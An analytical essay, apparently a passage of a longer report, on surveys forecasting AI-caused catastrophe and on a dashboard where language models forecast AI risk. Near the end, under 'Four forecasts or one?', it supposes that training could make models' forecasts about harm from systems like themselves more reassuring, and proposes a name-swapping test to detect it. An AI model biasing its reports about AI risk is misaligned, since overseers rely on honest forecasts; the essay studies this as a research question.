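Frequent surveys also make it possible to check forecasts quickly. In spring 2026, panellists predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by December and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.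 More than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by December had occurred in less than three weeks. The panel's forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on how fast AI improves, though one result doesn't show that the panel generally underestimates AI.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The ninth survey defined a global catastrophe as the 2022 tournament had. These are the median experts' answers for one caused by AI:

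| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow AI progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which compares it with higher forecasts from language models. The other rows come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

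Assuming rapid progress multiplies the forecast risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. These increases aren't estimates of cause and effect, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out about conditional forecasts in general. People who imagine rapid progress may also be imagining governments that decided not to slow it down.

The median forecasts for global catastrophe from all causes were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Under rapid AI progress, the 2100 figure rose to 15%. Subtracting AI's part leaves 5 points for other causes in both cases, so forecasters seem to have added the danger from faster AI to a fixed amount of other risk. The institute also calculated AI's share of each person's total risk. The median share among experts was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

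In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Those who attributed a large share of the total risk to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while those who attributed a small share to it thought the other dangers were substantial on their own.

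The panel thought much smaller disasters were likely. The median expert saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Panellists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

In 2022, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts for every AI catastrophe in the tournament. Here they gave a higher one than the experts did, so their low estimates of extinction probably don't come from a general reluctance to expect harm from AI. They may accept that AI will cause disasters but doubt that they will become enormous. The institute's written summary quotes only the experts' medians for the global catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether the two groups still differ on it.

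Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that the smaller event would happen by 2031 if it happened at all. For the experts, that implies a chance of about 16% by then. The Delphi panel's mean estimate was 22% by 2030 for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities alone, which required either far more deaths or the same $100 billion. This compares a median with a mean, but it is another reason to suspect that a minority of very high answers raised the Delphi figures.

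The three rows of the table also limit how likely rapid progress can be. Suppose one person held all these views and thought moderate progress at least as dangerous as slow progress. If *r* is their probability of rapid progress, then their overall risk by 2030, in per cent, must satisfy

$$0.3\ \ge\ 1\times r+0.08\times(1-r)$$

so *r* can be at most 24%. The figures for 2050 give a limit of 25%. Someone who came to think rapid progress was as likely as not would have to put the risk by 2100 at 6% or more. To use the scenarios properly, a reader therefore needs to know how likely the panel thinks each one is.

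### A share of votes reported as a probability

The launch paper in November 2025 said the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely mirror the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely mirror the slow one, but the survey had not asked for these probabilities.

The institute plans to ask the panel in December 2030 which scenario best matches the progress made by then, because no official statistic will show which one came true. In 2025, respondents predicted the result of that vote by estimating "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario.

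The share of the panel that a forecaster expects to choose a scenario can be very different from the probability the forecaster gives that scenario. Suppose a forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to see it as rapid. The right answer to the survey question is 23%, although this person gives the rapid scenario no chance. Another forecaster, who thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that every panellist will choose that scenario and a 77% chance that nobody will, should also answer 23%.

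In general, if *p* is the probability that the rapid scenario really is the best match, the expected share of votes for it is

$$p\times(\text{share if it is})+(1-p)\times(\text{share if it is not})$$

An answer of 23% fits almost any probability, depending on how well the forecaster expects the panel to recognise rapid progress:

| Share choosing "rapid" if it is the best match | Share choosing it if it is not | Probability implied by an answer of 23% |
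|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 2% | 44% |

Murphy and colleagues cited the 23% to support their claim that most experts reject the short timelines of AI company leaders. An expert who thought the true probability was 44% could have given the same answer as one who thought it was 5%, so the 23% only weakly supports that claim.

Within two weeks of publication, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that some of the institute's summaries confused votes with probabilities, and that they left out the words about the closest match and presented the 23% as the chance of the rapid scenario itself. That scenario includes AI that writes prize-worthy novels and robots that can fix the plumbing in any home. A world could fall well short of that scenario and still be closer to it than to the moderate one.

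Titotal also raised the error with the institute and published a full explanation of it. By 25 November, the institute had reworded both the report and its announcement, keeping the numbers but no longer presenting them as probabilities. Both now say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The institute's spring 2026 question about artificial general intelligence also relies on a future vote, but avoids this confusion because respondents estimate the probability of a definite event. The event is that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert gave 80%. A forecaster who expects the panel to be slow to admit that the system exists should still give a lower number than their own probability that it will exist.

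The risk forecasts don't contain this error, because respondents estimated the probability of a catastrophe under a scenario they were told to assume. But the 23% can't be used as the missing probability of rapid progress, even though it happens to be close to the 24% limit.

### Why 5% in 2026 and 12% in 2022?

The size of the catastrophe and the deadline can't explain the difference, because they were the same in both studies. By 2026, three and a half fewer years remained, but that would have lowered a 12% risk only to about 11.5% if the risk were spread evenly over time.

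The lack of debate in the panel doesn't seem to be the reason either. During the tournament, the AI experts' estimate of extinction risk fell from 6% to 3%. If discussion lowers estimates, a panel that doesn't discuss its forecasts should give higher ones.

The wording on causes may explain part of the difference. The 2026 survey asked about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", and forecasters could disagree about whether that includes a nuclear war started by an AI system's false alarm. But to bring 12% down to 5% on its own, the wording would have to exclude nearly three fifths of the catastrophes the 2022 experts had in mind, which is possible but seems like a lot.

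New evidence does not easily explain the lower estimate. AI improved enormously between the two studies, and the panel says that rapid progress raises the risk. Its members also expected AI to have a larger effect on society in 2026 than they had expected nine months earlier. News about what AI can do should therefore have raised the estimate. Reassuring news could have lowered it, as it did for some participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, but only if it outweighed the effect of all that progress.

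The main cause is most likely the change in who answered. The 12% came from about 30 AI specialists who had signed up for a tournament on existential risk. The 5% came from a much larger panel, whose members the organisers chose for their prominence and recruited to forecast AI in general. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, while weighting limits people with links to the movement to about 14% of the panel.

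To see how much that could matter, take the extreme case in which everyone with such links gives a higher answer than everyone without them. The group's median is then at the 86th percentile of the other members' answers if people with links make up 42% of the group, and at the 58th percentile if they make up 14%. The real difference must be smaller, because opinions overlap and the two studies measured these links differently. But answers about AI risk are so spread out that even a modest change in membership could halve a median.

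Chance may have contributed too. With 30 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the 10th-smallest answer to the 21st. Some specialists say less than 1% and others more than 10%, so this interval is wide and may well include 5%.

The forecasts for earlier dates only partly suggest that the 2026 panel was less worried than the 2022 experts. The median for 2050 fell from 5% to 2%, but the median for 2030 barely changed, from 0.35% to 0.3%, even though the time left had shrunk from about eight years to four and a half. Per year, the 2026 panel put the near-term risk about one and a half times as high as the 2022 experts had. Perhaps the 2026 panel consisted of less worried people reacting to more worrying news, but medians this close to zero are too unreliable to prove it.

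Asking the 2022 experts the 2026 question would show how much of the change came from surveying different people. If they still said about 12%, new evidence would be an unlikely explanation. The panel can't settle this for the years before it existed, but if the institute repeats the risk questions in 2027, it can compare each person's answers with the ones they gave in 2026.

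## The Automated AI Risk Outlook: language models as the forecasters

Members of a human panel can answer only a limited number of questions before they tire. On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts that large language models redo every week.

The institute uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one number. It takes at most one model from each family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model runs its own web searches, then submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

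The main questions are about a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, either from any cause or with AI as the "proximate cause", over periods from six months to the end of the century. Others cover AI-enabled disempowerment of humanity and the total harm from smaller incidents, such as cyberattacks and human-caused epidemics. An incident threshold might be either 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

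### The September forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute published these medians from 10 September. The table shows them beside the medians from the institute's expert panel and from the experts in the 2022 tournament.

| Global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI: language models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Caused by AI: expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
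| Caused by AI: tournament experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Any cause: language models, 2026 | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The models' forecasts differ from the 2026 panel's mainly on AI. The models' AI figure for 2050 is three times the panel's, but subtracting the AI figure from the figure for all causes leaves similar amounts, 2.5 percentage points for the models and 2.2 for the panel.

The dashboard reports the unweighted median, which limits how far one unusual model can move the result. With four forecasts, the median is the average of the middle two. The forecasts for 2050 ran from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Their mean must have been 5.25%, and their geometric mean of odds about 4.5%. The choice of average matters much less here than for human forecasts that span several powers of ten.

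The choice of models may matter more. If a new model replaced Opus 5 and forecast 7%, the median would rise from 6% to at least 6.5% even if the other three forecasts stayed the same. To show a real trend, the institute would need to compare the same models over time, as it did with the people on its panel.

The AI forecast for 2050 has already fallen. Harford (2026), a newspaper column of 23 September titled *The problem with P(doom)*, gave it as less than 5%, while the forecast for all causes was still 8.5%. News, a new model in the ensemble, or ordinary variation between runs could explain a drop of at least a sixth in under two weeks.

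AIRO also links risk to the speed of AI progress. The models' median forecast for the highest Epoch score on 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then assumed faster progress, using the score that its forecast gave AI a one in four chance of exceeding. Under this assumption, each model's forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose. The ensemble's rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

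### Parity with superforecasters

The main reason to take these forecasts seriously is ForecastBench, the institute's test of how well AI systems predict real events. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market" questions from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. For these, forecasters see the platform's current probability before they answer.

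The score is a Brier Index, which equals 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier penalty adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and an uninformed guess scores 50, according to Epoch AI.

*ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the test, found that expert forecasters beat the best language model (*p* = 0.01). *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead. By July 2026, the gap was small enough for the Forecasting Research Institute to announce likely parity in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

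The superforecasters' median still ranked first overall that month, with 69.3 points. The fourth-ranked entry had 67.7, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by Lightning Rod, the company that built the entry. On market questions alone, a system from Cassi AI had moved ahead of the superforecasters, and by 11 August it led by 76.6 to 75.6.

Parity here means that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. The one-sided *p*-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. If Google DeepMind's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven, so the superforecasters may well have been slightly better.

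The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. They come from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered later questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is fair. The institute itself warns that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

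Newer comparisons with human forecasters support the claim of parity. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system. In September, an AI system also won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

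Most of the systems with these records are specialised forecasting products, while AIRO uses general-purpose models with a search tool. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated in November 2026 that general models were about six months behind the specialised ones. If so, AIRO's four models were probably good short-range forecasters at launch, though not necessarily as good as superforecasters.

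### When there is no market price to copy

A forecaster could do well on the market questions just by repeating the market probability shown. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 resolved market forecasts, Dominus (2026) calculates that this would score 70.93. Cassi's system scored 5.67 points higher than that, and the superforecasters 4.67 points higher. But of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market probability shown, and none did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

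ForecastBench runs its own basic models on the same questions with and without the price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time. These models had no web search, so AIRO's should score higher than 51.5 without a price. Still, the comparison shows how much of a good score can come from seeing other people's estimate.

Published estimates are the closest thing to a market price for a global catastrophe. AIRO's models can find these estimates by searching the web, and their training data may have included them. The models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe are close to those of the tournament's AI experts at all three dates. Their 19% forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is also close to the 20% that the tournament's experts gave.

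This could be a coincidence, since the panel's lower figures were on the web too. But AIRO's forecasts are independent support for the 2022 experts only if the models didn't copy the experts' estimates. The sources each model lists would show whether its search turned up the tournament's results, but not whether those results were in its training data. A better test would be to add an invented expert estimate to the search results, 1% in some runs and 20% in others, and measure how much the forecasts changed.

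### Growth that may stop

Even a forecaster that doesn't copy could predict next month's events well and those of 2050 poorly. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models did worse on one kind of long-range question. They simulated 50 epidemics, showed language models the first 60 steps of exponential growth, and asked for a range of values up to 210 steps ahead. Later in each simulation, a public-health measure reduced transmission and cases fell.

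Models with higher scores on the Epoch index gave less accurate ranges (a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy), but they were more accurate when growth before the fall was linear (+0.61). The correlation also reversed across 1,339 seasonal measles outbreaks in US states before vaccination, where more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

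The more capable models detected the growth and extended it further, so the top of their range was far too high when growth stopped. They sometimes extended the trend even after stating that growth might stop. Given a series from Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but it still followed the trend, and its middle forecasts were about seven million times too high.

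AI progress may be this kind of series, and AIRO selects its models by the same index. Its forecasts aren't necessarily too high, though, because AIRO asks for probabilities of yes-or-no events. Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about a strategy game, even when they did worse on ranges there. But those questions were about ordinary outcomes, such as whether a treasury would be larger than before. The death of a tenth of humanity is far out in the tail, where the models' ranges went wrong.

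Forecasts of AI itself have tended to err the other way. Alexander says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. He cites the summer of 2026, when they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. A model that extends trends too far may therefore have done better on AI than a cautious one, at least while progress continues.

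### Four forecasts or one?

Averaging helps most when forecasters make different mistakes, and AIRO's four models come from just two companies. They also learned from much of the same public text and can search the same web. Suppose every pair of models has errors with correlation *ρ*. The average of *n* models is then as reliable as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters of the same quality. With a correlation of 0.8, four models are worth about 1.2 forecasters and a thousand are worth 1.25. The true correlation for catastrophes is unknown, because there are no outcomes to measure errors against. A median behaves much like a mean here, so the fairly narrow range of the four forecasts is weak evidence that the answer is near 6%.

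Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 AI systems was 12.08 points per question behind the professionals, while the ten best were almost level. The institute's choice of a few strong models is therefore sensible, but adding strong models from other companies could make the ensemble more varied.

Using other companies' models would also help address the concern that AI systems are forecasting harm from systems like themselves. Developers train their models in how to discuss AI, and this training could make the models' forecasts more reassuring or more alarming even if the developer didn't intend it to. The published figures show no obvious sign of reassurance, since the models estimate a higher risk from AI than the panel does and about the same risk from other causes. But the panel's estimates may be too low, and agreement with people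 can't show whether a forecast is honest. To test for bias, a researcher could have each model forecast harm from its own developer's systems and from a rival's, with the companies' names switched at random.

### Wording and consistency

Prompts can change how well models forecast, but a prompt that improves one kind of forecast may do nothing for another. When Merrill and colleagues gave models COVID-19 case counts as bare numbers, the more capable models did worse (−0.49), but they did better (+0.39) when the prompt named the country and the starting date. A general reminder that the trend might not continue made little difference, and naming the series didn't help with hyperinflation.

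AIRO's published medians pass the simplest tests of consistency. The risk rises with time, and the risk from AI is never higher than the risk from all causes. The short-term figures look stranger. The models gave an AI catastrophe a 0.01% chance within 12 months and a 0.47% chance by the end of 2030, which means the average yearly risk after the first 12 months would be about 14 times as high. The models may be forecasting rapid change, or they may assign very low probabilities to any event in the next year. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that AI forecasting systems still sometimes misapply probability.

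### What cheap forecasts make possible

Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. With language models, a researcher could quickly run the six-group experiment on answer scales and lists of rare events, and each run would start without memory of the last. Running the same prompt many times would show how much the answer varies by chance. But 912 runs of one model are not equivalent to answers from 912 people, and a wording effect found in models might not exist in humans.

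Models can also answer large numbers of conditional questions, although they may not be good at them yet. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the institute had found models significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Specialists he spoke to thought models were still behind top superforecasters, and were preparing a new test. Until that test has results, the factor of 1.42 deserves less trust than the forecasts it multiplies.

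Even an accurate conditional forecast may not measure cause and effect. One remedy is to ask about many background conditions at once. In the earlier example of an arms treaty that had no effect, separate forecasts for good and bad relations would each have shown the same risk with and without a signature. Covering every combination of ten such conditions would be too much for a human panel but feasible for a model. This corrects only for conditions that somebody thought to include.

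The institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, the strategy game that Merrill and colleagues used. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it many times to see what the change causes. A model that fails at this would be hard to trust on real policies, though one that succeeds might still fail outside the game.

Models of cyber risk need many estimates of this kind. One established framework, which Jackson and colleagues describe, splits the risk into how often attackers strike, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss would be. More detailed models make the chance of each step in an attack depend on the steps before it, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated estimates of these chances. A researcher could ask language models to answer as the missing specialists, but would first need to compare the answers with those of real specialists and,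 where possible, with the results of test attacks, because telling a model to answer as a malware analyst gives it no new evidence.

Cheap forecasts may be most useful for smaller disasters. AIRO's thresholds start at about a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses, and Harford points out that people can observe disasters of that size and perhaps learn something from them about larger ones. The institute could score these forecasts as each period ends and check whether events the models gave a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty. Running the models every week won't speed up this check much, because 26 weekly forecasts about overlapping six-month periods depend on many of the same events.
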